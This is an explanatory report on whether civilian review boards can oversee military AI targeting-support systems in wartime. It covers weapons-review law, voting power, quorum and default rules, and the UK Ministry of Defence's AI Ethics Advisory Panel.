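# Civilian oversight of military decision-support AI: whether review boards can function under wartime command

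## Decision-support AI, command and the review board

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and recommend options to a human, who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to manage supplies, forecast conflicts, run wargames, and find and rank targets. Targeting has drawn most of the controversy. A review board has a defined remit to examine a system, policy or operation and to advise on it, approve it or stop it. Some governments have given civilians seats on boards that deal with military technology. It is uncertain whether such a board can hold real authority over targeting software during a war, especially when most of its members come from the armed forces or the intelligence services.

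Few boards have reviewed targeting AI in wartime, so most of the evidence comes from boards that examined autonomous weapons, surveillance programmes, arms purchases or a single disputed air strike.

People who call for a review board can mean one that approves systems or one that reviews every strike. A board that approves systems examines the software, the people who will operate it and the rules they will follow, then decides whether the armed forces may use it. It meets occasionally and may have weeks or months to decide. A board that reviews every strike would have to sit day and night alongside the chain of command, which runs from the head of government through commanders to the units that act. Its members would share in each decision to kill. The objection that a committee cannot keep pace with a battle is much weaker against a board that only approves systems.

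### What the software does

Computers have helped officers make decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a fixed formula, so the same input always produces the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and it is often hard to trace how they got from input to output.

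Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs of decision-support systems into descriptions, predictions and recommendations. A system may flag a vehicle in drone footage, forecast where an enemy column will be by morning, or nominate a building for attack. Some systems do all three. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it. They still use the term because it is standard.

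### One target, from sensor to strike

Armed forces divide targeting into phases. Blanchard and Bruun condense those in several published doctrines into four: setting objectives, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. US doctrine has six. In real operations, phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones, but an invented example shows the usual order. In this example, an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets.

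The commander has already set an objective, such as stopping rocket fire on a border district. AI contributes little at this stage, and Blanchard and Bruun call its use more aspiration than reality.

Drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations then come in. No team of analysts could go through it all, so software sorts it. The software might detect that lorries of a certain type stop at the warehouse at night, and that phones from earlier launch sites keep turning up there. It then adds the warehouse to a list of suggested targets. This is a nomination, and nobody has yet decided to attack anything. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes the US definition of a target as something "considered for possible engagement or other action".

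Analysts vet the nomination by comparing the software's inference with other intelligence. They check whether this is the right building, whether it holds rockets, and who else is inside. This is the first point at which a human can reject the nomination. But the software has already shaped the choice, because the analysts are looking at this warehouse and not at the places it ranked lower.

Software can help planners choose a weapon and a time to strike, and estimate the harm to civilians. One American company has advertised a chatbot that advises on which munition to use. Computer models for estimating civilian harm are much older, and they often leave out secondary explosions, which is a serious omission when the target building stores rockets.

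A legal adviser then considers whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective, whether the planners have taken all feasible precautions, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must make such advisers available to their commanders when necessary. The US Air Force's *AFDP 3-60 Targeting* has a section on the role of the judge advocate, or uniformed lawyer. The commander, not the adviser, makes the decision. In a US Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting guide for students, the fourth of six phases is called "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment".

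If the commander approves the strike, a unit gets the mission. Software may track the target while the aircraft is on its way, and the crew can still break off if a school bus pulls up at the target. Afterwards, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and planners use the results in the next round.

Formally, humans decide at every important point: they vet the nomination, choose the weapon, approve the strike and release the bomb. How much those decisions are worth depends on the conditions in which people make them. People tend to trust automated output over their own reasoning, especially when they have little time. Psychologists call this automation bias. In the bad outcome that Blanchard and Bruun describe, an operator passively approves whatever the system recommends. They use the term "control architecture" for the arrangements that determine who may authorise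 what, under which conditions and with how much automation. Their example is Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets in Gaza. Humans formally authorise each strike, but the system reportedly works in rapid cycles, with little to slow the move from recommendation to attack.

A review board would need to examine how analysts use the software as well as its code. It would need to know how many minutes an analyst has for each nomination, what evidence appears on the screen, and how often analysts reject the software's suggestions.

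### Why weapons reviews may miss it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the warehouse example, an operator would send a drone into the district with a profile of the suspect lorries, and the drone would strike the first match it found. If it mistook a bread van for a rocket carrier, the error would kill people directly, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system would kill people only if someone believed it and acted on it.

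The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. A decision-support system whose users approve everything it recommends comes close to being an autonomous weapon, whatever its official category.

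Whether decision-support AI counts as a weapon matters because the main international duty to review new military technology applies to weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Autonomous weapons plainly fall under the article, but software that only informs a human is a harder case because the treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method".

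Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that targeting software qualifies as a means of warfare. On a common definition, the term covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as suspected fighters, and Gospel both help their users find enemies to attack, so Buchan counts them as means of warfare even though humans make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not count. The ICRC takes a similar view of systems that influence how forces use their weapons. This reading of the treaty is sensible, but Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

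This argument does not apply to the United States, which has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. That policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", and a 1979 army definition, which Buchan cites, limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. A targeting sensor inside a missile is likely to get a legal review as part of the missile, but software at headquarters that picks the missile's target may get none.

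Even where Article 36 applies, it does not require a board. A standing committee, a single ministry official or, as Buchan notes, a commander in the field with a legal adviser can do the review. Most reviews are secret. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by one estimate fewer than 20 countries carry out reviews.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja suggest that states can avoid the definitional dispute by asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function, without first settling whether the system is a weapon. Any government could adopt this approach now, but none is required to. A new treaty is not close. A UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, which was about autonomous weapons rather than decision-support software, ended with an agreement to continue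 talks until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Three meanings of "civilian"

A government that promises civilian oversight of such software may mean any of three things by the word.

In the loosest sense, a civilian is anyone not serving in the armed forces. That includes an engineer at the defence ministry, an intelligence analyst, a missile company's sales director and a general who retired last month.

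"Civilian" can also mean a political official, such as a president or defence minister, who directs the armed forces from outside their ranks. It has this meaning in "civilian control of the military", the principle that generals obey the elected government. That principle covers who commands, but not whether anyone outside the government checks the commands.

In the narrowest sense, a civilian is someone with no defence ties, and independent oversight needs such people. An independent board member here means someone who has no such ties and whom the body under review cannot remove at will. An affiliated member serves in, recently served in or is paid by the armed forces, the defence ministry, an intelligence service or their suppliers.

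A board's civilian membership can easily hide its lack of independence. For example, a nine-member board might have a deputy minister as chair, three ministry officials, two intelligence analysts, two executives from defence suppliers and one university professor. A minister could truthfully call this board entirely civilian, but it has at most one independent member, and none if the professor's laboratory depends on defence contracts. One independent member's influence would depend on the board's voting and quorum rules.

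Civilian control can also conflict with independent oversight. A defence minister who overrules a board of outsiders is exercising civilian control as intended. If the board can overrule the minister, unelected people can stop an elected government from fighting as it sees fit, and anyone who wants a board with real power has to accept some of that.

### Where a board could act

A board could step in at five points between the first contract and the aftermath of a strike. The times below are rough estimates for comparison, and practice varies between armed forces.

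| Point of review | What the board would examine | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Supplier's claims, test data, contract terms | Months or years; less under fast-track buying |
| Fielding | Tests in realistic conditions, operators' training | Weeks or months |
| Rules of use | Permitted targets, who may authorise, minimum checks | Days or weeks |
| Single strike | Evidence for one target, expected civilian harm | Minutes to days |
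| After the fact | Logs, decisions, actual harm | Weeks to years |

Reviewing a system at purchase gives the board time to work before the government commits itself, but the product keeps changing afterwards. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service, because suppliers revise the software continually and hold much of the performance data that a reviewer would want. A board that approves version one in January may know little about what analysts are using by June. Buchan would require a new legal review only after a material change. That rule is workable for a drone that gets a lighter frame, but it is much harder to apply when engineers retrain a targeting model on data from a different city.

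When a system is fielded, a board can ask for evidence that it works where soldiers will use it. Such evidence is often limited. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

A board that approves systems also needs a say over changes to their rules of use, which get less attention than they deserve. Reviewers can attach conditions to an approval, such as limiting the system to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings. But the approval means very little if a commander can later cut the time for vetting from an hour to a minute without going back to the board.

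Reviewing every strike individually would require many panels. If a headquarters considers 100 targets a day and a board spends 30 minutes on each, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, or seven panels each sitting for eight hours. At 1,000 targets a day, it would take 63 panels. Some targets also have to be struck quickly. Human Rights Watch recounts that promoters of ASGARD, a prototype targeting system the British army tried out in Estonia in 2025, said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A board could perhaps review a small class of planned strikes, such as those with unusually high expected civilian deaths. The United States once required commanders to get approval from someone more senior when expected civilian deaths exceeded a set number, but the decision always stayed within the chain of command.

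A board that reviews a strike afterward faces no battlefield deadline. Its review comes too late for anyone the strike killed, but it can change the rules for later strikes if someone recorded what the software showed and what the analyst did with it. A board with a say in buying the software can insist that those records be kept.

A board that reviews a system's purchase, fielding or rules of use can only advise unless it has the power of prior approval, which means that the system may not go ahead until it has passed review.

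### What war changes

In wartime, the time available for review is the first thing to shrink. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, some months after US forces had used AI-enabled targeting in their war with Iran, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some of this time pressure comes from the enemy, as when a rocket launcher drives off after five minutes, but armed forces also create some of it themselves. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. The argument concerns the law of war, but it also applies to review boards. An armed force that buys software to move faster has a weak case for claiming that it is now moving too fast for review.

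Secrecy, already high, also increases. To examine targeting software in use, board members need access to intelligence, which requires a security clearance. The state's own security services usually decide who gets one. People with a defence career tend to have a clearance already, while an outsider may wait months, so urgency favours affiliated members even if nobody intends it.

Many governments gain emergency powers in wartime, which may let them buy equipment without the usual procedures, rule by decree or postpone appointments. A review board can then lose its authority without anyone abolishing it, if an official waives a required review or the government leaves seats on the board empty.

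Deference to commanders is harder to measure. The law of war already allows them a margin of judgement, since it tests an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. This margin is justified because the commander knows the ground and answers for the soldiers' lives. Those reasons apply much more weakly to the approval of a system. A brigade commander has no special insight into a model's error rates, such as how often it confuses bread vans with rocket carriers.

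## How seats, quorums and vetoes decide who controls a board

The ministry board described earlier had eight affiliated members and one professor. Suppose a government sets up a more balanced board of nine, with five affiliated members and four independents, each with one vote. The armed forces may not use a targeting system until the board approves it. Approval takes a simple majority, which is five of the nine votes.

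If the five affiliated members of a nine-seat board always vote together, the four independents never change a result with their votes, even though they hold 44% of the seats. The affiliated members can approve a system that all four independents oppose and reject one that all four want. The independents can still argue, and may sometimes persuade someone.

### Measuring the power of a vote

In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, a study of how Americans elect their presidents, Banzhaf (1968) measured a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of votes in which that voter could change the outcome by switching sides. This fraction is one form of the Banzhaf index.

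On the nine-member board, any member's eight colleagues can vote yes or no in 256 ways. That member's vote decides the outcome only if exactly four colleagues vote yes, which happens in 70 of those combinations. So each member has a power of 70/256, or about 27%, as long as everyone votes separately.

If the five affiliated members vote as a bloc, they hold 100% of the power and the independents hold none. An independent's vote is decisive only if exactly four of the other eight members vote yes. The bloc casts five yes votes or none, and the other three independents cast at most three, so the total is never four.

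The independents gain a little voting power only if an affiliated member breaks with the bloc. If four affiliated members vote together and the fifth votes freely, each independent is decisive in 2 of the 32 possible combinations of votes, or about 6%. The bloc of four is decisive in about 94%.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had already proposed a different index. It measures how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time, in every possible order. For the board with a solid bloc, it also gives the bloc 100% of the power and the independents zero. Shapley and Shubik warned that voting rules can hide a bias in power that the rules' designers neither suspected nor intended. A minister who gives independents four seats in nine may honestly believe that they have some control.

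*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) argues that Shapley and Shubik's index treats power as a share of a prize that the winners divide, while Banzhaf's treats it as influence over the outcome. (The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out essentially the same measure as Banzhaf in 1946, but almost everyone forgot about it.) A board that approves software has no prize to divide, so Banzhaf's idea of power fits better.

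Neither index predicts how people will actually vote. Banzhaf says he counts every combination of votes as equally likely because he wants to measure only the rules. Estimating how often a board would approve a system requires some assumption about how its members lean.

### When members make up their own minds

Officers and intelligence analysts disagree with each other, so voting as a solid bloc is an extreme case. Suppose instead that each affiliated member approves a proposed system with probability 0.9, each independent member does so with probability 0.5, and no vote influences another. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

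All five affiliated members vote yes 59% of the time, and the independents' votes then don't affect the outcome. Exactly four vote yes 33% of the time, and approval then requires a yes vote from at least one of the four independents, which happens in 94% of those cases. Exactly three vote yes 7% of the time, and approval then requires at least two independents, which happens in 69% of those cases. Including the rarer cases, the system is approved about 95% of the time.

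Even if the seats are reversed, so that independents have five and affiliated members four, the system still passes about 90% of the time. The affiliated members usually supply four of the five votes needed, and at least one independent usually supplies the fifth.

A concurrent majority rule, which requires a separate majority of one group as well as a majority of the whole board, has a much larger effect. If approval by the original board also requires the votes of at least three of its four independents, a system passes only about 31% of the time.

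The results depend on how sceptical the independents are. The table keeps each affiliated member's chance of approving at 0.9 and varies each independent's chance.

| Board | Independents at 0.2 | Independents at 0.5 | Independents at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five affiliated, four independent | 80% | 95% | over 99% |
| Four affiliated, five independent | 52% | 90% | over 99% |
| Five affiliated, four independent, and three independents must agree | 3% | 31% | 82% |

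The column for 0.2 might describe a system with poor test results. Reversing the seats does matter there, cutting the approval rate from 80% to 52%, but about half of such systems still get through. The column for 0.8 shows a drawback of the concurrent majority, which holds up nearly one in five of the systems that independents are generally inclined to accept. In a war, some of those systems might have saved lives. The assumption of separate votes also makes the ordinary boards look better than they are. Members who sit through the same ministry briefing are likely to lean the same way afterwards, which brings the affiliated members closer to voting as a bloc again.

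In political science terms, the concurrent majority creates a second veto player. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A group that decides by majority counts as one, and three is a majority of four. On the board with a solid affiliated bloc, that bloc is the only veto player. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder with more veto players, wider differences between their views, and greater unity within each group. A government that has conceded a veto can therefore greatly weaken it by appointing independents who share the ministry's views.

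In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) examined 76 American federal commissions and found only six that require certain members to be present or to approve an action. One is the Access Board, which writes accessibility standards for disabled people and must have at least seven members of the general public in its quorum. Another is the Federal Election Commission, which needs votes from members of two different parties to take any action when it has fewer than four members. Congress set the Access Board's requirement by statute, while the Federal Election Commission put its own in its rules of procedure. Neither body deals with the military, but both examples show that such a rule takes only a sentence or two to write. Bednar and Phillips also point out that these rules can leave a board unable to act even when it has plenty of members, because it lacks the right ones.

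### Does affiliation predict votes?

Everything above rests on the guess that affiliated members approve nine times in ten. The main theoretical reason to expect such a high rate is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later writers described a less deliberate process, in which regulators rely on an industry for information, colleagues and future jobs, and gradually come to see problems as the industry does. A board that reviews targeting software would be very vulnerable to this, because the armed forces and their suppliers hold the test data and employ most of the people who can explain it.

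Military review boards seldom publish their votes, so the most useful evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote on drugs and discloses many of the experts' financial ties. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) found that members with ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its product than members without ties. Members who also had ties to that company's competitors were not more likely to vote for it.

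An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* (2006) gives less support to the capture view. They found only a weak relationship between members' ties and their votes, and calculated that excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any meeting they studied.

The two findings are compatible. Ties can shift individual votes without changing many outcomes if most votes are lopsided, much as reversing the seats in the example lowered the approval rate only from 95% to 90%. A serving officer, whose pay and promotion come from a single employer, looks more like the panel members with ties to one company. That comparison is suggestive at best, because an officer's tie to the army also includes experience that may make the officer a harsher judge of bad software than a professor would be.

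People also misjudge which loyalties will shape votes. Felsenthal and Machover recount that Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc and the large states would dominate. Party, region and economic interest ended up dividing representatives far more than state lines did. A military board might split between the services, or between engineers and commanders. Appointments can also create blocs. Research cited by Bednar and Phillips finds that presidents give more weight to loyalty when they fill their own party's seats on commissions than when they choose the head of an agency. If a minister does the same, affiliated members may vote alike because the minister chose them for their loyalty.

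So affiliation is probably a moderate predictor of votes, and 0.9 may be too high or too low for any given board. The case for a concurrent majority doesn't require an exact figure, because under that rule the approval rate depends almost entirely on the independents.

### Quorums and empty seats

A quorum is the number or kind of members who must be present, or in office, for a board to act. It prevents a handful of members from deciding for everyone, but it can paralyze the board when too many are missing. The word is Latin for "of whom". Bednar and Phillips trace it to the commissions that English kings gave to justices of the peace. These named certain justices and required one of them to be present. A rule requiring at least two independents to attend would be close to the original meaning.

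If the nine-member board has the usual quorum of five, its five affiliated members can continue a meeting after the four independents walk out in protest. The independents cannot meet without at least one affiliated member, so the affiliated members can end a meeting by leaving together.

Raising the quorum to seven would require at least two independents to attend. Three independents could then block a meeting by staying away, but so could any three affiliated members. The effect of a quorum also depends on who counts towards it. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes a quorum of members present from a quorum of members who do not abstain. An independent who attends to argue against a system and then abstains counts towards the first kind of quorum but not the second.

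Vacancies raise a further problem, which Bednar and Phillips explain using a nine-member body. Under a fixed quorum, five members must attend however many seats are empty. Under a quorum based on members in office, a board with only five members left can act when three attend. Suppose the government never fills the four independent seats. Under the second rule, three affiliated members are a quorum, and if decisions need only a majority of those present, two people can approve a targeting system on behalf of the nine-seat board. Requiring five votes for approval would prevent this, but many boards have no such rule. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a majority of a quorum may act for the whole body unless a statute provides otherwise.

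The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and antitrust agency in that case, went further in 2005 by basing its quorum on members who are in office and not recused. Kelley Drye's *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* (2018) explains that this allows a single commissioner to act for the agency.

Bednar and Phillips report in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal* that Congress strongly favours fixed quorums, while commissions that write their own rules lean towards flexible ones. Boards have a motive to choose flexible quorums, since they want to keep working. A fixed quorum stops a few remaining members from acting alone, but it also lets a government disable a board by removing members or failing to replace them, as happened to several American commissions in 2025. Whether this helps the government depends on what happens when the board cannot act.

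### When the board does nothing

The default rule determines what happens to a system or operation if the board does not act. If the rule requires prior approval, a new system stays off until the board approves it; otherwise, the system runs until the board objects.

If a board needs seven members for a quorum, three independents who boycott it over a system they consider reckless could leave it unable to act. This would stop the system if it needed the board's approval. But if the system were already running and needed only the absence of an objection, it would keep nominating targets, because the only body that could halt it could no longer do so.

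The default can matter just as much when everyone attends. Take the board on which any decision needs five votes, including three from independents. If a system needs the board's approval before it can run, it runs about 31% of the time. Now suppose the system is already running and the board needs those same votes to stop it. The members and their leanings are the same as before, so each affiliated member objects with probability 0.1 and each independent with probability 0.5. An objection passes about 5% of the time, so the system keeps running in about 95% of cases.

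When all nine members vote and a simple majority decides, the default makes no difference, because one side always has at least five votes. The default matters when a decision needs more than five votes, a seat is empty, or a meeting doesn't take place, all of which are likely in a war.

Felsenthal and Machover describe the sociologist James Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, which explains the result. A concurrent majority gives independents a great deal of power to prevent action but very little to initiate it, and halting a system already in use means initiating action. A government that wanted independents to have real authority over running systems could let any two of them suspend a system, or make every approval expire after six months unless the board renewed it. Expiry is more reliable because it also works when the independents'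 seats are empty.

Congressional review of American arms exports involves neither a review board nor AI, but it shows how a similar permissive default works over decades. The president notifies Congress of a major sale and may go ahead after 15 or 30 days unless Congress passes a law against it. The president can veto that law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members introduced 102 joint resolutions and 172 concurrent resolutions against sales between 1974 and May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Fact Sheet* (2022). None has ever blocked a sale, according to the CRS's *Arms Sales* (2026). In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

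A president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) counts three uses of this waiver before 2019. Administrations of both parties used it in 2019 and in every year from 2022 to 2026. Giroti wants to reverse the default for some sales, so that they could not go ahead until Congress voted for them.

However, a strict default can have the weakness of giving more power to whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which one side writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. The worse the outcome of rejection is for the others, the more the proposer can extract from them.

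Suppose the ministry proposes a ceiling on how many target nominations analysts may take from the software each day, and wants it as high as possible. The board's middle member, whose vote decides, thinks 40 is right and prefers whichever ceiling is closer to it. If rejection means switching the system off, which amounts to a ceiling of zero, this member will accept anything up to 80, because 80 is no further from 40 than zero is. If rejection leaves last year's ceiling of 30 in place, the ministry can get no more than 50.

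Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget could fall back to very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's level. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to push through large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The equivalent for a military board would be to keep the last approved version of a system running under its old limits while members consider the new one. Members could then reject the new version without taking software away from troops in the middle of a battle. This protection should not cover a system that has never passed review, or the armed forces would have a strong incentive to field systems before seeking approval.

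*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) challenges the idea that defaults matter so much. Its theoretical model has a proposer who can make one proposal after another, adapting each to the result of the last vote. Under fairly broad conditions, the proposer ends up with its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. Suppliers revise military software continually, so a ministry could easily come back with version after version. This is a good reason to let the board write its own amendments and to limit how often the ministry may resubmit a system. The default still matters when a board cannot meet, because the proposer's strategy depends on votes being held.

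### Powers outside the vote

Whoever appoints the independents may have more influence than anyone who votes. In the table, replacing independents who approve half the time with ones who approve 80% of the time raises the approval rate under a concurrent majority from 31% to 82%. The power to remove members also gives a minister influence over the board, and the minister may never need to use it if all the members know it exists.

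The chair usually decides when the board meets and what it discusses, and so can prevent a vote on a system by keeping it off the agenda. This is harmless if the system needs prior approval, because it can't be used without a vote. But if the system can run until someone objects, keeping it off the agenda lets it continue. Bednar and Phillips note that presidents often control nominally independent commissions through their appointments and choice of chair.

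Members with other jobs will also depend on the secretariat, the permanent staff who gather evidence and draft the papers. If those staff are on loan from the ministry, the board sees the system largely as the ministry describes it. Staff can even exercise a board's authority. Many American commissions have delegated powers to their employees, and the Supreme Court has suggested that such delegations can remain valid after a commission loses its quorum.

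Independent members who are denied security clearances can lose their say in the board's decisions. Suppose the intelligence service refuses to clear two of the four independents, and uncleared members may not vote. If the rules still require three independent votes, the board can approve nothing, and the service has blocked its own system. If the rules count only cleared members, the two remaining independents hold the veto, and the service has chosen them by deciding whom to clear. A board's founding rules need to specify whether the number of independent votes required falls when members are denied clearance, and should preferably give someone outside the service the final say on clearances.

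Money matters for a similar reason. A board with its own budget can hire engineers to test a model on data the supplier has not chosen. Otherwise, it has to rely on what the supplier presents.

Outvoted members may still have some influence if they can publish a dissent, even a short one with the secrets removed. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by resolution, but the Congressional Research Service reports that strong congressional objections during consultations have changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. This influence depends on officials caring what the objectors think and on the objectors learning of the plan before it is carried out.

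## Advisory panels in Britain, France and the United States

An advisory panel has influence only when officials choose to listen, as they sometimes do when Congress objects to an arms sale. Panel members cast no binding votes, so blocs and majorities don't matter, though the choice of members still shapes the advice. Britain, France and the United States have all asked such panels what their armed forces should and shouldn't do with AI. None of the panels was responsible for approving a targeting system, so their records mostly show how much influence outsiders have when a ministry is writing policy.

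### Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The British Ministry of Defence created its panel in 2021 with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. In *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the Centre described the panel's job as "constructive challenge" and said the panel had no formal decision-making powers.

The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference make the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, chair of the panel. Four other seats go to defence officials: the chief scientific adviser, the director general for security policy, the director for strategy, and the deputy chief of the defence staff for military strategy and operations, who is a senior officer. Everyone else joins by invitation. The ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit acts as secretariat, so the people who write AI policy also write the panel's briefings and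 minutes. The panel meets formally at most once a quarter, although the chair can call extra meetings, and members may get the papers as little as 48 hours ahead.

The ministry controls the panel more through its chair, the Permanent Secretary, than through its number of seats. Members advise the Permanent Secretary, who is responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics and can decide how much of the panel's view to pass on. The Permanent Secretary also rules on whether a conflict of interest disqualifies a member. Outside members may talk about military AI in general terms but may not reveal panel discussions beyond what the ministry has made public, so a member who thinks officials have ignored good advice has no right to publish a dissent.

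The terms contain no quorum, voting rule or default rule. No project has to wait for the panel, so if it doesn't meet for a year, every targeting programme carries on as before.

In practice the chair soon passed one rank down, to the Second Permanent Secretary. Paul Lincoln, who held that post in 2023, told a parliamentary committee that he was responsible to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). An official with that job has good reason to want early warning of ethical problems, but also to avoid advice that would slow the strategy.

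### The meeting of 3 December 2025

The panel's eleventh meeting dealt directly with decision-support AI. It lasted 90 minutes and was the panel's first since February, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Chief Scientific Adviser Tim Dafforn chaired it in place of the director general for transformation. The ministry was reorganising and had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

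Members spent the first part of the meeting on a planned update to the ministry's AI policy. Some of their advice was about presentation, such as explaining terms more clearly and getting senior figures to champion the message. More substantially, they wanted the ministry to give people working with AI real ways to disagree with the machine. They also called it a missed opportunity that the government's Strategic Defence Review, published earlier in the year, included too little on Britain's part in shaping the law and norms on military AI.

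Alex Blanchard then presented the paper he had written with Laura Bruun comparing autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. He told members that efforts to reduce the risk should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. In the discussion, members warned against looking only at targeting, because software used earlier in planning can have an "invisible" influence on later decisions. They also suggested that future doctrine should cover how to trace many small AI-assisted steps and who checked each one.

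The meeting produced three actions but no decision about a system. One member would share a conference speech, the secretariat would plan regular meetings, and members would send in any further thoughts on the policy. The plan for regular meetings responded to members' complaint that the ministry could do more to let them inform policy, starting with more frequent meetings.

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record that officials said they intended to present a high-level analysis of the ministry's Responsible AI Assurance Statements at the next meeting. The December minutes record no such presentation. The analysis would have shown members more about how the armed forces were applying the principles than another policy discussion could.

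The dates on the panel's minutes show a gap between July 2022 and April 2023 almost exactly as long as the 2025 gap of more than nine months. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that officials at the first meeting promised frequent sessions followed by a quarterly cycle. The panel met 11 times from early 2021 to the end of 2025, compared with about 20 meetings on a quarterly schedule.

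### Who was in the room

Seven members attended the December meeting. The table groups them by the ties listed in the minutes. It leaves out the supporting officials and Blanchard, who was a guest.

| Member present | Post | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Dafforn (chair) | Chief Scientific Adviser, Ministry of Defence | Affiliated |
| Nick Colosimo | BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company; visiting professor at Cranfield | Affiliated |
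| Merel Ekelhof | Exchange officer at the US Defense Department's AI office, attending in a personal capacity | Affiliated |
| Mariarosaria Taddeo | Oxford professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute | Affiliated if Dstl funds the fellowship |
| Darrell Jaya-Ratnam | Managing director, DIEM Analytics | Depends on the firm's clients |
| Peter Lee | Professor of applied ethics, Portsmouth | No tie listed |
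| Richard Moyes | Managing director of Article 36, a campaign group on weapons | No tie listed |

Dstl is the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Between three and five of the seven members were affiliated, depending on how the two uncertain cases are counted.

Lee and Moyes come closest to being independent, but strictly speaking the panel had no independent members, because the ministry's terms of reference give outside members no fixed period of office and no protection against removal. A government could fix this by adding a sentence that guarantees each outside member a three-year term.

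Not all of the panel's members attend its meetings. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) included two lieutenant generals and two directors general, and an air vice-marshal came to the February 2025 meeting. No officer of comparable rank attended in December. This made the uniformed side look weaker, but it also meant that fewer of the people who would command the use of targeting software heard members' warnings about it.

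A member's ties did not reliably predict how critical she would be. Taddeo, whose fellowship is named after a ministry laboratory, gave the bluntest public account of the panel's limits. In 2023 she told the House of Lords committee that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback. According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023), she said that a 90-minute meeting full of well-prepared experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. Capture theory predicts that such ties soften criticism on average, which allows for exceptions, and a tenured Oxford professor risks less by speaking out than a serving officer does.

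### Advice that changed something

The best evidence for the panel's influence is the five AI ethics principles the Ministry of Defence published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry says the panel's expertise underpinned them. In November 2024 it issued a directive, JSP 936, that requires its development and use of AI to align with these principles, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024). Principles that had passed through an advisory panel thus became an internal rule within about three years.

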